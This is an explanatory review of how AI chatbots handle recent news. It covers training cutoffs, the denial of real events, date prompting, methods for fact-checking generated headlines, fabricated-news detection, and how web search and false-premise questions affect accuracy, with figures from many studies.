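A model with old information can also reject real news. US forces captured Nicolás Maduro, the president of Venezuela, on January 3, 2026. Shortly before 9 a.m. Eastern time that day, *WIRED* asked the free default versions of several chatbots about the capture, according to Slashdot's *The US Invaded Venezuela and Captured Nicolás Maduro*.

CJR's *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don’t They?* (2026) quotes ChatGPT as replying, "That didn't happen." The AI search service Perplexity also rejected the question's premise and suggested that such claims probably came from "misinformation or hypothetical scenarios". Gary Marcus notes in *Why ChatGPT can’t be trusted with breaking news* that Claude and Google's chatbot did not make this mistake.

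The training text for that version of ChatGPT ended in September 2024, when Maduro was in office. An event's absence from the training text doesn't show whether it never happened or happened after the cutoff. Developers also want chatbots to correct a *false premise*, an untrue assumption built into a question, and a question about an invasion that is missing from the training text appears to contain one. Perplexity's spokesperson told *WIRED* that its system had flagged the question as "likely fraud".

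*WIRED* called the wrong answers "expected behavior" for models with a training cutoff. The Tow Center for Digital Journalism, which wrote the CJR article, disagreed. It asked ChatGPT the same question on January 5, and this time the chatbot searched the web and answered correctly. OpenAI is unlikely to have retrained the model in two days, so the Tow Center blamed the system's failure to search the first time.

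The Tow Center's test explains why ChatGPT lacked the news, but the denial was a separate error. Even without a search, ChatGPT could have said that its information ended in 2024 and that it could not confirm the report. In *LLMLagBench*, for example, Gemini 2.5 Flash declined to answer 99% of the questions about events after its last drop in score. However, those questions came with an invitation to write "I don't know", while *WIRED*'s question presented the capture as a fact.

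Some models also get the date wrong. Van Adrichem and colleagues cite a November 2025 post in which the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy described a model that would not accept that it was 2025 and accused him of trying to trick it. Two months earlier, the programmer Simon Willison had reported that a Google model placed December 2024 in the future, although its documented cutoff was June 2025. Missing training text cannot explain that error, because December 2024 was six months before the cutoff.

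Some scepticism is useful, because users could easily mislead a chatbot that accepted every news report they gave it. But when a researcher uses a model to check headlines, that scepticism may lead it to mark a true recent headline as fabricated.

### What a date in the prompt can fix

Adding today's date to the prompt changes the year a model gives when asked, but the model can still treat recent years as the future. Van Adrichem and colleagues fine-tuned a small OLMo 2 model on conversations that included the year, then tested it with each year from 1900 to 2250 given as the current year. It repeated the right year 94.6% of the time, but its verb tense matched that year in only 1.7% of cases. A larger model, Qwen3.5-27B, always gave the right year and matched the tense 53% of the time.

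Including a date in the prompt can also bring out newer facts that the model has already learned. When Hossain and colleagues' models ranked the old office-holder above the new one, putting a date before the question reversed the order 61% to 81% of the time. Asking for the "current, most up-to-date fact" worked only 15% to 42% of the time, perhaps because that wording doesn't include the date.

The position of the date matters too. Phan and Nguyen put it in the system prompt, ahead of the user's message, and switched off the models' step-by-step reasoning. Of twelve models with knowledge of the Vietnamese reform, ten still gave only the old province for 68% to 100% of addresses. Starting the question with "As of" and the date worked better, and when reasoning was also switched on, seven of eight models never gave the old province alone. A date-lookup tool helped little, since five of six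 models never used it when reasoning was off.

Adding a date to a question can also introduce new errors. When Phan and Nguyen added dates to their questions, two Chinese models, Kimi-K3 and GLM-5.3, began assigning places that had not changed province to a neighbouring one. Their accuracy on such places fell by about 20 percentage points. The date seems to have led the models to answer as if something must have changed.

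Researchers sometimes tell a model to assume a past date so that it answers as if it were living then. Qian and colleagues told GPT-5 to assume that it was the last day of the month before the figure in question. GPT-5 then claimed to already know the figure 1% of the time, down from 39%, but its accuracy barely changed, from 76% to 75%. Someone who asks for headlines "as of May 2023" may likewise get text that draws on later events.

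None of these experiments asked for headlines, but their results suggest putting the date in the request, for example by asking for news from the month before December 5, 2026. This can help only with events the model has read about. If the requested month is after the model's cutoff, the model may put that date on an old event or make up a new one.

Dates also have little effect on a model's answer when the user supplies the document. *Stale-Document Poisoning* (2026) gave models 50 pieces of once-valid evidence that newer evidence had replaced. Changing only the date of the question made little difference to how the models used the evidence. When the document stated the period it applied to, as news articles rarely do, Qwen-72B switched to the newer answer in all 50 cases, and Llama-70B did so in 47 or 50, depending on the format.

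## How can a generated headline be checked?

A fact-checker can compare a headline with the public record by splitting it into single claims, setting the date as of which to judge them, searching for evidence, and labeling each claim. Since 2023, researchers have automated most of this work, mainly for biographies and other long answers. Headlines are shorter, but they often leave out the date and source that a checker needs.

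### Splitting the headline into claims

A headline can be partly true. Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*, found that 40% of ChatGPT's sentences mixed facts their source supported with facts it did not. They therefore split each text into *atomic facts*, short statements with one piece of information each, and calculated the share that a chosen source supports.

Yi-chat's headline "California Supreme Court Rejects Proposition 8, Legalizing Same-Sex Marriage" splits into two such facts. The claim that the court rejected Proposition 8 is false, but the court did legalize same-sex marriage, so the headline scores 50%. The split also loses the headline's implication that the first event caused the second.

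*ElementCheck* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2026) keeps the sentence whole to avoid such losses. The method maps the stated connections between the people, places and things in a sentence. If the map is simple, a language model checks the whole sentence at once. If it is complicated, the model checks each connection separately, using the full sentence as context, and runs a new search for any it cannot settle. The sentence is refuted if any one connection is refuted. This rule suits headlines because a single false detail can mislead a reader even if the rest is accurate.

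### Fixing the date of judgement

Neither method has a label for old news. Both would count the headline "Taiwan legalized same-sex marriage" as supported today, because a search will find plenty of reports that it happened. To catch outdated headlines, the checker has to add the implied date to the claim. If the model wrote the headline on December 5, 2026, and the checker counts events from the past month as news, the claim becomes "Taiwan legalized same-sex marriage between November 5 and December 5, 2026".

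It helps to check a headline's claim both with and without its date. If the record supports the claim only without the date, the headline is outdated. If the record supports neither version, the headline may be fabricated.

The date on a web page does not reliably show when the events it describes happened. Obituaries of Pope Francis from April 2025 describe appeals he had made years earlier, so a search tool that favours recent pages could make an old appeal look new. *TEMPO* (2026), a method for testing forecasting models on past events, has a language model read search results for each claim and work out when the fact first became public. *TEMPO* uses this date to catch information from after a model's supposed cutoff, but a checker could use it to find the age of the event in a headline.

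*Beyond the Evidence Coherence Trap* (2026) describes other systems that place the claim and the evidence on a shared timeline, built from publication dates and time expressions in the text. Using dates seems to help. *The Next Phase of Scientific Fact-Checking* (2025) cites a study in which a time-aware checker improved by 15% on macro F1, an accuracy measure that gives every label equal weight.

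Stored answers go out of date too. For test questions whose answers change, *When Benchmarks Age* (2025) used the latest answers found online instead of those supplied with the test. A checker who reuses last year's answers could mark a correct new headline as false. Anyone repeating a check later also needs the date of the original judgement and copies of the pages, because the web will have changed.

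### Searching for evidence and labelling the claim

Min and colleagues used Wikipedia as their source. They asked three systems for biographies of 183 people and hired freelancers to split and label the text, which cost about $4 per biography. ChatGPT scored 58%, and the search-based chatbot Perplexity scored 71%. The researchers then automated the work with language models, whose scores differed from the human ones by less than 2%.

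*OpenFActScore* (2025), an open-source version, notes that the method assumes that every fact is equally important, that nobody could dispute whether the source supports a fact, and that the source does not contradict itself. These assumptions often fail for news. For example, early reports of a disaster give different death tolls. And in "UAE legalizes same-sex marriage, becoming first Gulf state to do so", the claim that the law changed matters far more than the claim that the UAE was first.

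SAFE (Wei et al., 2024) checked claims against Google Search results instead of Wikipedia, and rewrote vague claims so that they made sense on their own. Song, Kim and Iyyer (2024), in *VERISCORE*, objected that both earlier methods tried to check everything, including statements such as "3.2 is a number". Their method extracts only *verifiable claims*, which describe a single event or state in enough detail to identify it. It then uses each claim as a search query, and a language model decides whether the results, at most ten, support the claim. Human raters preferred the claims it extracted to SAFE's 93% of the time.

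VeriScore also ignores fiction. When GPT-4 wrote stories, the method extracted only about three claims per hundred sentences. With an ambiguous prompt such as "Write 10 news headlines", the model that extracts the claims might treat the list as fiction and leave out the headlines that a checker wants to test.

| Method | What it checks | Where it looks | Labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| FActScore | Every atomic fact | Wikipedia | Supported, not supported |
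| SAFE | Facts that pass a relevance test | Google Search | Supported, not supported |
| VeriScore | Verifiable claims only | Google Search | Supported, unsupported |
| ElementCheck | Whole sentences, or parts of complicated ones | Web search | Supported, refuted, not enough information |

Newer methods try to make checking more efficient. *VeriFastScore* (2025) is a faster version of VeriScore. In *EAVer* (2026), a single AI agent splits the text into claims, groups them by subject and rates its confidence in each one. It searches only for groups that contain a claim of medium or low confidence. This saves searches but looks risky for outdated headlines, because the agent could rate an old fact as high confidence and label it as supported without a search.

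Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026), in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, tested how reliable VeriScore's labels are. Two of the researchers independently labelled 300 claims, and VeriScore matched their consensus 84% of the time. Among the claims on which the two researchers agreed, 97% of those VeriScore accepted had support, but so did 35% of those it rejected.

### When a search finds nothing

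Rejections are unreliable because "unsupported" usually means that the search found no clear evidence either way. Song and colleagues had people label 320 claims. Search results supported 176 of them, contradicted 9 and left 135 unsettled. Because contradictions were so rare, the researchers combined the contradicted and unsettled claims into a single "unsupported" category, in which more than nine in ten claims were unsettled.

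The result also depends on which source the checker uses. When Amatya and colleagues rechecked claims in model-written biographies against each person's Wikipedia article, those articles supported only two-fifths of the claims that a web search had supported. The models' scores for the same text fell by about 20 percentage points.

This matters most for local news. Newspapers around the world report on a national law, but a town council's vote may appear in only one small paper, behind a paywall or on a page that search engines have not indexed. Min and colleagues found a similar problem with obscure people. ChatGPT's score fell from 80% for the best-known people to 16% for the rarest. Language models make more errors about rare subjects, but Wikipedia also has less information about them. When the researchers reviewed 30 of Perplexity's facts that had been labelled unsupported, they found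 three labelling errors, typically because the fact was missing from the person's own page.

A failed search is stronger evidence of fabrication for some types of news than for others. Suppose half the headlines of each type are real, and a search never finds evidence for a fabricated one. If the search finds evidence for 98% of real headlines about national laws, an unconfirmed headline about a national law has a 98% chance of being fabricated. If it finds evidence for only half of the real headlines about town councils, that chance falls to 67% for an unconfirmed council headline.

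A better check is to look for the event where it should have been recorded, such as in the council's minutes or a court's list of cases. If that record is complete, a missing entry is strong evidence that the event did not happen. But this takes time, and some records are not public. *VEX-Bench* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that checking false articles cost 3 to 169 times as much as generating them, and that some claims citing real institutions could not be verified.

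The safest course is to give a separate label to headlines that make a specific claim the checker could not confirm or refute. *Conformal Factuality Control for Multi-Hop Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) separates "unverifiable" claims from "non-factual" ones. For headlines, a label such as "unresolved" would be clearer, because "unverifiable" could also describe a headline that makes no specific claim to check.

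### Scoring ten headlines

Suppose a model writes ten headlines, and a checker classifies three as true and current, three as outdated, two as fabricated and two as uncheckable. The error rate depends on what counts as an error and which headlines go into the total.

| What counts as an error | Headlines in the total | Error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Fabricated | 8 checkable | 2/8 = 25% |
| Fabricated or outdated | 8 checkable | 5/8 = 62.5% |
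| Fabricated or outdated | All 10 | 5/10 = 50% |

The first rate suits a study of fabricated news, and the second suits a reader deciding how far to trust headlines that make a definite claim. The third is the share of all the headlines that would mislead someone who took them as today's news. An automated checker that ignores dates and labels vague headlines "unsupported" would give a different rate, 40%, because it would accept the three outdated headlines and reject the two uncheckable ones.

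Vague headlines can lower all three rates. If the model replaced its two fabricated headlines with uncheckable ones, the rates would fall to 0%, 50% and 30%, but the list would contain no more real news. This could easily happen. *LLM-Generated Negative News Headlines Dataset* (2025) found that a language model's negative headlines rarely contained proper nouns, and a headline without names is harder to check. Names may have been rare because the stories were negative, so the pattern may not hold for other news.

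The second rate also depends on how long news counts as current. If one of the outdated headlines describes an event from five weeks ago, extending the window from four weeks to six makes it current and lowers the rate from 62.5% to 50%. If the checker cannot determine whether one of the two headlines counted as fabricated is real, the first rate could be either 12.5% or 25%.

A study should therefore publish the number of headlines in each state, along with the window and the date of judgement. Readers can then calculate whichever rate they need.

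### Headlines written from an article

Checking is easier when a model writes a headline for a particular article, because the checker has only one document to read. Most research on hallucination in headlines deals with this grounded task. *Why is this misleading?* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2023) describes a model that turned the article "Cambridge University moves all lectures online until summer 2021" into "Cambridge university to stop online lectures". The university and the subject are right, but the meaning is reversed. The researchers collected more than 6,000 pairs of articles and headlines and trained a detector that also briefly explains its verdict.

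*Multilingual Fine-Grained News Headline Hallucination Detection* (2024) extended this work to 11,469 pairs in five languages. Annotators with journalism degrees sorted the faults into seven types, including a wrong number, missing key information and an opinion presented as fact. The first two annotators gave the same overall verdict for 74% of the pairs, and others reviewed the rest. The best detector was also right about 74% of the time. That is a modest result, because a detector that approved every headline would have been right about two-thirds of the time, the share of headlines that the articles supported.

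Automatic scores can miss factual errors. *Challenging the Abilities of Large Language Models in Italian* (2025) describes an Italian test that uses one program to assess whether a headline belongs with its article and another to assess whether it reads as if a person wrote it. Neither program checks the facts, and two professional journalists who read a small sample of the headlines found subtle factual problems.

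A headline can also mislead without containing an invented fact. Hagar, Agustianto and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Not Wrong, But Untrue*, gave three AI tools up to 300 documents about attempts to ban TikTok in the United States. They asked five questions, from a broad one about the main arguments to a detailed one about particular court cases. Of the 40 responses, 12 contained at least one hallucination. The rate was 40% for ChatGPT and Gemini, and 13% for NotebookLM, a Google tool that cites its sources.

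Few of the errors were invented names or numbers. More often, a tool made an overconfident claim about a document, such as that it was "written for a general audience", when nothing in the text supported this. The tools also dropped attributions, so that a senator's opinion about TikTok's dangers was presented as fact.

In a headline, this would turn "Senator Calls TikTok a Security Threat" into "TikTok Is a Security Threat". A checker who searches the web for the second claim will find many people who agree with it and may well label it supported, even though the headline presents a disputed opinion as settled. The multilingual dataset has a category for this error, but the other methods above offer only variations on true and false.

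Hagar and colleagues' study covered one topic, and one person labelled all the responses, so it is a better guide to the kinds of errors than to how common they are. The tools it studied also worked from supplied documents. A model that writes headlines from memory has no documents to rely on, so it may well invent more facts.

*Two-Level Meta-Rubrics for Evaluating Open-Ended Generation* (2026) criticizes claim-level checks for reducing an answer to a flat list of separate yes-or-no items. Ten accurate headlines about arrests would get a perfect score even if the model left out every acquittal.

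### Asking the model again

A checker with no outside evidence can still test whether a model's answers are consistent. SelfCheckGPT, which Manakul and colleagues introduced in 2023, samples several answers to the same prompt and compares them. The idea is that a model will usually repeat a fact it has learned, while details it makes up will vary from one answer to the next.

*HalluScan* (2026) uses a simple version of this test. It collects five answers and splits each into claims. For each pair of answers, it divides the number of shared claims by the total number of distinct claims. If two answers contain four claims each and share three, their agreement is 3/5, or 60%. The average over all pairs measures how consistent the model is.

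*Semantic entropy*, which Farquhar and colleagues described in *Nature* in 2024, groups answers by meaning and measures how widely they are spread. "Seven to two" and "7–2" go into the same group. If *p* is the share of answers in each group, the entropy is:

H = −Σ *p* log₂ *p*

Suppose a checker asks a model ten times for the tally of a council vote, and it answers 7–2 four times, 6–3 three times, 5–4 twice and 8–1 once. The entropy of these answers is about 1.85 bits, which suggests that the model is guessing. If all ten answers were 7–2, the entropy would be zero.

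To apply these tests to a list of headlines, the checker first has to turn each headline into a question, such as "What did the California Supreme Court decide about Proposition 8?", and then compare the answers. Comparing the lists directly does not work. Two lists of ten true headlines about immigration may not overlap, because there is so much news about it.

A more serious problem is that a model can repeat an error. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) asked models trivia and science questions and took 15 extra samples for each wrong answer. They called an error *self-consistent* if all the samples had the same meaning as the wrong answer. They then measured how often semantic entropy rates a random wrong answer as more suspect than a random right one, which would happen 50% of the time by chance. It did so 82% to 92% of the time for errors that varied between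 samples, but only 36% to 54% of the time for self-consistent errors. Larger models made fewer of the varying errors, but about as many self-consistent ones.

Outdated claims are likely to pass a consistency test. If a model learned from thousands of pages that Thomas Tuchel coaches Paris Saint-Germain, it can give his name in every sample. The test correctly shows that the model is consistent, but the answer is years old. This would explain why Elbadry and colleagues found that consistency was hardly better than chance at picking out facts that had changed.

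Ganesh, Shokri and Farnadi (2026), in *Rethinking Hallucinations*, also found that detection methods mostly measure consistency, not correctness. They list outdated information among the causes of errors that persist however the question is worded. They suggest changing a question's format as well as asking it again. On one medical test, changing the format barely affected a model's overall accuracy but changed its answers to more than half of the questions. Rewording can therefore expose some guesses that look stable under a single wording, but not an outdated fact that the model gives every time.

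Comparing different models can help more. Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made self-consistent errors. But two models are more likely to repeat the same outdated claim than the same random mistake, because both may have been trained on the same old web pages.

### Asking a model to spot fabricated news

A checker could instead show a headline to a language model and ask whether it is fabricated. Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *One Fabrication Is Enough*, tested this with 975 news passages, in 195 sets of one fabricated article and four genuine passages. Four models saw each passage separately, with the date, but could not search for evidence.

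The last column of the table, calculated from the two rates before it, gives the share of flagged items that would actually be fabricated if 10% of all items were.

| Model | Fabricated passages flagged | Genuine passages flagged | Flags that would be correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 92% | 20% | 34% |
| GPT-5.6 | 100% | 42% | 21% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 100% | 53% | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 100% | 68% | 14% |

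The models caught nearly every fabrication, but they also flagged 46% of genuine passages overall. Zhang and Stadie attribute this to the difficulty of telling real news from invented news after a model's training cutoff. In a separate test of a filter that removed flagged passages, three of the models discarded 47% of fresh genuine articles.

The models could still tell which passage was the most suspicious. When Zhang and Stadie told them that exactly one passage in a set of five was fabricated, they picked the right one in 94% of the sets, compared with the 20% expected from guessing. This task is easier than judging one passage alone, because a model only has to compare the passages with each other and doesn't have to decide how much suspicion is enough to call one fabricated. Someone checking ten generated headlines does not know how many are fabricated, so the 94% figure does not apply.

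An older experiment shows the same lopsided pattern. In 2024, DeVerna and colleagues asked ChatGPT 3.5 about 40 political headlines, half of them true. According to *Beyond AI advice* (2026), the model correctly identified 90% of the false headlines but only 15% of the true ones. It was unsure about 65% of the true headlines and called the other 20% false.

False alarms are less common for older news. Lai (2026), in *Are LLMs More Skeptical of Entertainment News?*, gave four models real articles from a collection published in 2020. GPT-5.2 called 12% of the hard news and 21% of the entertainment news fake, while DeepSeek-V3.2 called 7% and 18% fake. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash made few such errors on either kind. These rates are much lower than in Zhang and Stadie's test, perhaps partly because the models had read about the events during training, but the two studies also used different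 models and prompts.

The difference between the two kinds of news could distort comparisons between topics. In some of the errors Lai examined, the model had treated claims about private life as impossible to verify. If a model labels news fake more readily on one subject than another, it will seem to find more fabrication there even when the true rates are equal. Its verdicts may also be unstable. When Lai retested DeepSeek-V3.2 on 249 entertainment articles it had wrongly called fake, it changed its answer for 94.

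Even a detector that catches almost every fabrication will produce mostly false alarms if fabrications are rare. Suppose 100 of 1,000 headlines are fabricated, and a model catches 95% of them but also flags 46% of the genuine ones. It will flag 95 fabricated headlines and 414 genuine ones, so only about 19% of the 509 flagged headlines are fabricated. If half of the 1,000 headlines were fabricated, the share would rise to 67%.

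The headlines that the model does not flag are more useful. In the first case, only 5 of these 491 headlines are fabricated. A checker who can accept an error rate of about 1% could set them aside and search for evidence on the other 509, which would cut the work roughly in half. This assumes that the model does as well on headlines as it did on Zhang and Stadie's passages, but those were up to 220 words long, and a ten-word headline gives the model much less text to work with.

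## Does web search solve the problem?

Web search makes a language model's answers about recent news much more accurate, but it does not solve the problem. A model can fail to search, find the wrong page, rely on an old one or accept a false statement in the user's question. Researchers have measured how often these failures happen, but they asked models questions about the news instead of asking for headlines.

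### How much search helps

In *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026) tested six chatbots every day from February 9 to 22, 2026. Each day they collected the top articles from six BBC services: US & Canada, Arabic, Hindi, Russian, Turkish and Afrique, which publishes in French. A language model wrote 25 questions a day from each service's articles, 2,100 in total. One question was what stage the actor James Van Der Beek's cancer had reached when doctors first detected it. Every question included the date and five possible answers, and every chatbot could search the web.

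On average, the chatbots answered 88.1% of the questions correctly.

| Chatbot | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 95.6% |
| Grok 4 | 95.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 93.7% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 90.4% |
| GPT-5 | 85.0% |
| GPT-4o mini | 69.0% |

Gemini 3 Flash also wrote the questions, so its narrow lead over Grok 4 may not mean much. The companies have since released newer models.

This accuracy depended heavily on search. With search switched off for the US & Canada questions, accuracy fell by 31 to 46 percentage points, to between 51% and 61%. Grok 4's errors rose from less than one a day to about twelve, out of 25 questions.

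The main scores overstate how well the chatbots would do in conversation, because the questions were multiple-choice. Suzgun and colleagues tested this with one day's questions in April 2026. The chatbots got 86.9% right with the five options and 70.2% to 71.1% right without them, depending on which of three language models graded the answers. Not all of the additional failures were false statements, because the graders also counted responses such as "I could not find" as wrong. Longer answers leave more room for error, and the broadcasters' audit of AI assistants found significant problems in many such answers.

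*LIVENEWSBENCH* (Zhang, McKeown and Muresan, 2025) used only open questions. Most of its results come from 200 human-checked questions based on news from November and December 2025. Without search, models answered 3.5% to 21.5% of questions correctly. With up to five searches and five page visits per question, the reasoning version of DeepSeek V3.2 rose from 10% to 84.5%, but GPT-OSS-120B rose only from 10% to 27%.

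The search system matters as well as the model. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 82% with the search program that Zhang and colleagues built, but 40% with Anthropic's own search service. GPT-5.2 scored 74% with the researchers' program and 90% with OpenAI's service. The researchers could not control how many searches the companies' services made, so they could not tell which part of a system caused the difference. Even so, a researcher who reports using a model "with web search" needs to say which search system it was.

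### Why the scores without search differ so much

The five answer options explain much of the gap between 3.5–21.5% in one study and 51–61% in the other. A model that can answer 21.5% of the questions and picks at random from five options on the rest would get about 37% right. If it could also rule out two wrong options on each remaining question, it would get about 48%, and ruling out three would bring it to about 61%. A model can often rule out wrong options in news questions, because many stories involve people and disputes already covered in its training data.

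The open questions were also harder. Zhang and colleagues built most of them from several articles about the same event and tried to exclude any that a model could answer from older knowledge, but some remained. One asked which US agency had struck a Venezuelan dock that drug smugglers allegedly used. Several models correctly named the CIA without searching, probably because of its long history of covert operations abroad.

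A model writing headlines is not given answers to pick from, so the open questions are the closer comparison. But it can choose which events to write about, and it may know some of them well, so a score of 10% on the open questions does not mean that 90% of its headlines would be false.

### Whether a model searches at all

When web search is switched on, the model usually decides when to use it. ChatGPT had not searched when it denied that US forces had captured Nicolás Maduro. *Confident Fools or Careful Searchers?* (Pathirage and Srijomkwan, 2026) tested how well five products make this decision. The test used 200 questions about details in news articles from November 17 and 18, 2025, and 200 general knowledge questions that needed no search.

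GPT-5 mini and Grok 4 Fast searched on 90% to 92% of the news questions but only 1% of the general ones. Mistral Small searched on just 20% of the news questions, and was right on 38 of the 39 where it did. On the 152 news questions where it did not search, it answered 42 correctly and 20 incorrectly, and chose "Not enough information to answer" on the other 90, even though a search could have supplied the information.

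The wording of the question affected this decision. The table compares news questions with and without a time word, such as "recent", "latest" or a year.

| Product | Searched, with a time word | Searched, without one |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 98% | 82% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 99% | 77% |
| Mistral Small | 34% | 2% |

The prompt "Write 10 news headlines about the topic of 'Death Penalty'" contains none of the time words on Pathirage and Srijomkwan's list. A chatbot with search available could well write the headlines from memory, especially if it interprets "write" as a request for sample headlines. Asking for this week's headlines would specify the period and probably make a search more likely.

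Pathirage and Srijomkwan describe many flaws in their own study. Their code recorded a search for every Gemini response, whether or not Gemini had searched, and Claude 3.5 Haiku's search results may not have reached its final answers. GPT-5 mini never received the instruction to search only for current information or obscure facts, which was meant for all the products. Some questions referred to "the article" without naming it, and others had the wrong answer marked as correct. They ran each question only once, and they decided only after collecting the data to compare time words.

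These flaws make the exact percentages doubtful, but they probably don't explain the gap between Mistral Small and Grok 4 Fast. Both models received the instruction that discouraged searching, but Grok 4 Fast still searched on 90% of the news questions.

*Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (Amani, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found a gap of about the same size with 1,000 prompts from real users. GPT-5.3-chat searched the web on 14% of them and Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 83%. Part of the difference comes from the instructions that companies give their models. When the researchers gave o4-mini, another OpenAI model, the search instructions written for GPT-5.3-chat, it searched on 478 prompts instead of 634, still more than three times as many as GPT-5.3-chat.

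Searching more did not always make answers more accurate. Amani and colleagues reran the prompts on which each model had used optional web search, this time with search off, and had a language model rate the factual accuracy of both sets of answers out of 5. GPT-5.3-chat scored 3.50 with search and 2.81 without it, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 3.29 with search and 3.41 without. Claude searched so often that many of its searches may have been for facts it could have given correctly without searching. These were everyday prompts, so search may still help with news.

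### Answers from the wrong source

Even when a chatbot searches, it can find the wrong page. Suzgun and colleagues sorted all 1,497 errors in their test into eight types.

| Type of error | Share | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieval failure | 38.8% | The search found nothing useful, or too little |
| Source divergence | 32.7% | The chatbot used a page on the same topic with different details |
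| Answer formatting | 9.2% | The chatbot found the right information but gave its answer in an unusable form |
| Inference override | 8.2% | The chatbot put its own reasoning or prior beliefs ahead of the evidence |
| Entity misbinding | 4.5% | The chatbot attached a fact to the wrong person, organization or place |
| Reading comprehension | 3.3% | The chatbot found the right page but misread it |
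| Temporal misalignment | 1.8% | The chatbot confused time periods or gave outdated information |
| Qualifier binding | 1.5% | The chatbot dropped or misused a word such as "proposed" |

Three language models sorted the errors. All three agreed on only 54.5% of them, and no person checked a sample, so the shares are approximate.

The first two types make up 71.5% of the errors. In one case, the BBC reported that US tariff revenues had reached $240 billion the previous year, but Gemini 3 Pro answered $320 billion. It had found that figure in reports from late 2025, one of which gave it as an annualized rate, but the figure did not answer the question. Source divergence accounts for 490 errors, or about 4% of the study's 12,600 answers.

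Every chatbot was least accurate on Hindi questions. Their average accuracy was 79.3%, compared with 88.9% to 91.3% for the other five services. The chatbots could write Hindi fluently but often relied on English pages with different details. For example, BBC Hindi reported that 7% of the world's merchant sailors are Indian, while English reports put the figure at 10% to 12%, and GPT-5 answered 10%. For Hindi questions, the chatbots cited English Wikipedia more often than any Hindi news outlet.

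Some of this gap may have other causes. The researchers sent every question from servers in the United States, where search engines may favour English pages. BBC Hindi also publishes more local, transport and education stories, and the chatbots got such stories wrong more often in other languages too.

Search is generally weak on local news. Retrieval failures were concentrated in questions about small incidents, local officials and people whom few outlets had covered. Search therefore helps least with details that a model is also unlikely to have learned during training.

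### Why date errors look rare

Temporal misalignment accounts for only 1.8% of the errors, but Suzgun and colleagues think the true share is higher. Each error received only one label, and many date errors also involved the wrong source. For example, a chatbot might give the date of an article instead of the date of the event, or the date of a decree instead of the date of the earlier vote. Such an error could be labeled source divergence instead.

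The test also gave the chatbots few chances to present old news as current, because every question stated the date and most asked about a detail from that day's coverage. A question like "Who runs PayPal?" gives a model much less indication that it needs current information.

Walters, Chen and Toni (2026), in *Retrieved but Not Read*, tested for outdated answers more directly, using 225 facts that had changed after the models' training cutoffs. On August 8, 2026, they asked GPT-5.6 Luna, a small OpenAI model, whether Alex Chriss was the CEO of PayPal. It searched once, got 18 results, opened none of them and answered yes, although Enrique Lores had replaced Chriss on March 1.

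In that response, Luna relied on *snippets*, the short extracts in a list of search results, as it did in 53.6% of the cases where it searched. Walters and colleagues gave Luna and several open models identical search results. The answers were outdated 6.4% of the time when a model opened no page, compared with 1.3% when it cited a page it had opened.

Those rates alone do not prove that opening pages prevents errors, because models might open more pages for some kinds of questions than for others. Walters and colleagues provide better evidence from a smaller experiment, which tested whether models would accept outdated claims about which team an athlete played for. The open model gemma-4-31b accepted 14 of 50 claims when it had to find the relevant Wikipedia page itself, and none when the page was in its prompt.

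Another open model, qwen3-8b, still accepted 8 of 49 outdated claims after reading the page. In some of these failures, its internal calculations favoured the new club at first, then switched back to the old one just before the answer. This suggests that what a model learned in training can outweigh a page it has just read.

Readers can catch some of these errors by following the links in an answer. When models gave an outdated answer to an open question that asked for a source, the cited page contradicted the answer in 27 of 33 cases. But Luna's answer about PayPal cited an old article on the company's own website, which would have seemed to confirm it.

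### Is the search or the model at fault?

Suzgun and colleagues conclude that the main difficulty is finding the right source, because chatbots that find it usually answer correctly. *Look It Up* (Kale, 2025, updated 2026) supports this. Four models from OpenAI and Anthropic answered 288 questions whose answers had changed after their training cutoffs. With built-in search, limited to two searches, they got 61% to 71% right. With a separate system based on Google Search, they got 85% to 91% right. Kale attributes most of the failures to badly worded searches and poor choices of source.

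Hu, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Where and Why Search-Augmented LLMs Fail When Reasoning over Rapidly Evolving Knowledge*, concluded instead that distracting pages in the search results were the main cause of failure. They examined the failures of GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro on difficult questions about changing facts. The models had often found everything they needed, but conflicting information misled them. To identify these cases, the researchers first gave the model only the documents it needed, then added the other pages from its search. If it succeeded the first time and failed the second, they blamed the added pages.

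The difference arises partly because Hu and colleagues chose questions that required a model to combine information from several pages, while each BBC question asked for one detail. Differences in how the studies label errors may also contribute. Suzgun and colleagues present Gemini 3 Pro's answer about tariffs as a retrieval and grounding failure, but the model had also found an estimate of $240 billion and rejected it. Under Hu and colleagues' method, the same error might count as distraction. Better search would prevent some wrong answers, but a model also has to choose well between sources that disagree.

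### Questions that contain a false premise

In another test, Suzgun and colleagues changed one detail of a real event to create a false premise. The civil rights leader Jesse Jackson died in February 2026 at the age of 84. One altered question stated that his son, Jesse Jackson Jr., had died at 84, and asked for the son's birth name. The correct choice was "None of the above", but GPT-5 chose "Jesse Louis Jackson" and did not mention that the son was alive.

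Four chatbots each answered 100 of these altered questions. Their accuracy ranged from 19% to 70%, compared with the 88% to 96% they had scored on ordinary questions from the same service.

| Chatbot | Pointed out the false premise | Chose the right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 59% | 70% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 80% | about 55% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 78% | 46% |
| GPT-5 | 36% | 19% |

GPT-5 accepted the false premise 64% of the time, neither questioning nor correcting it. Its accuracy was close to 17%, the rate expected from random guessing among six options. Grok 4 often reached the right answer without mentioning the false premise, while Claude 4.5 Sonnet often detected it but still chose a wrong option.

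For someone reading the news, a warning that a question contains a mistake matters more than which option the model chooses. *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (2026) describes a scoring rule that, for a question such as "Do leopards with wings fly faster than birds?", accepts any response that declines to answer or points out the mistake. Claude 4.5 Sonnet did better by that standard than its 46% suggests. GPT-5 did badly by either standard, because what it wrote about the son's name was true but could still have led a reader to believe that the son had died.

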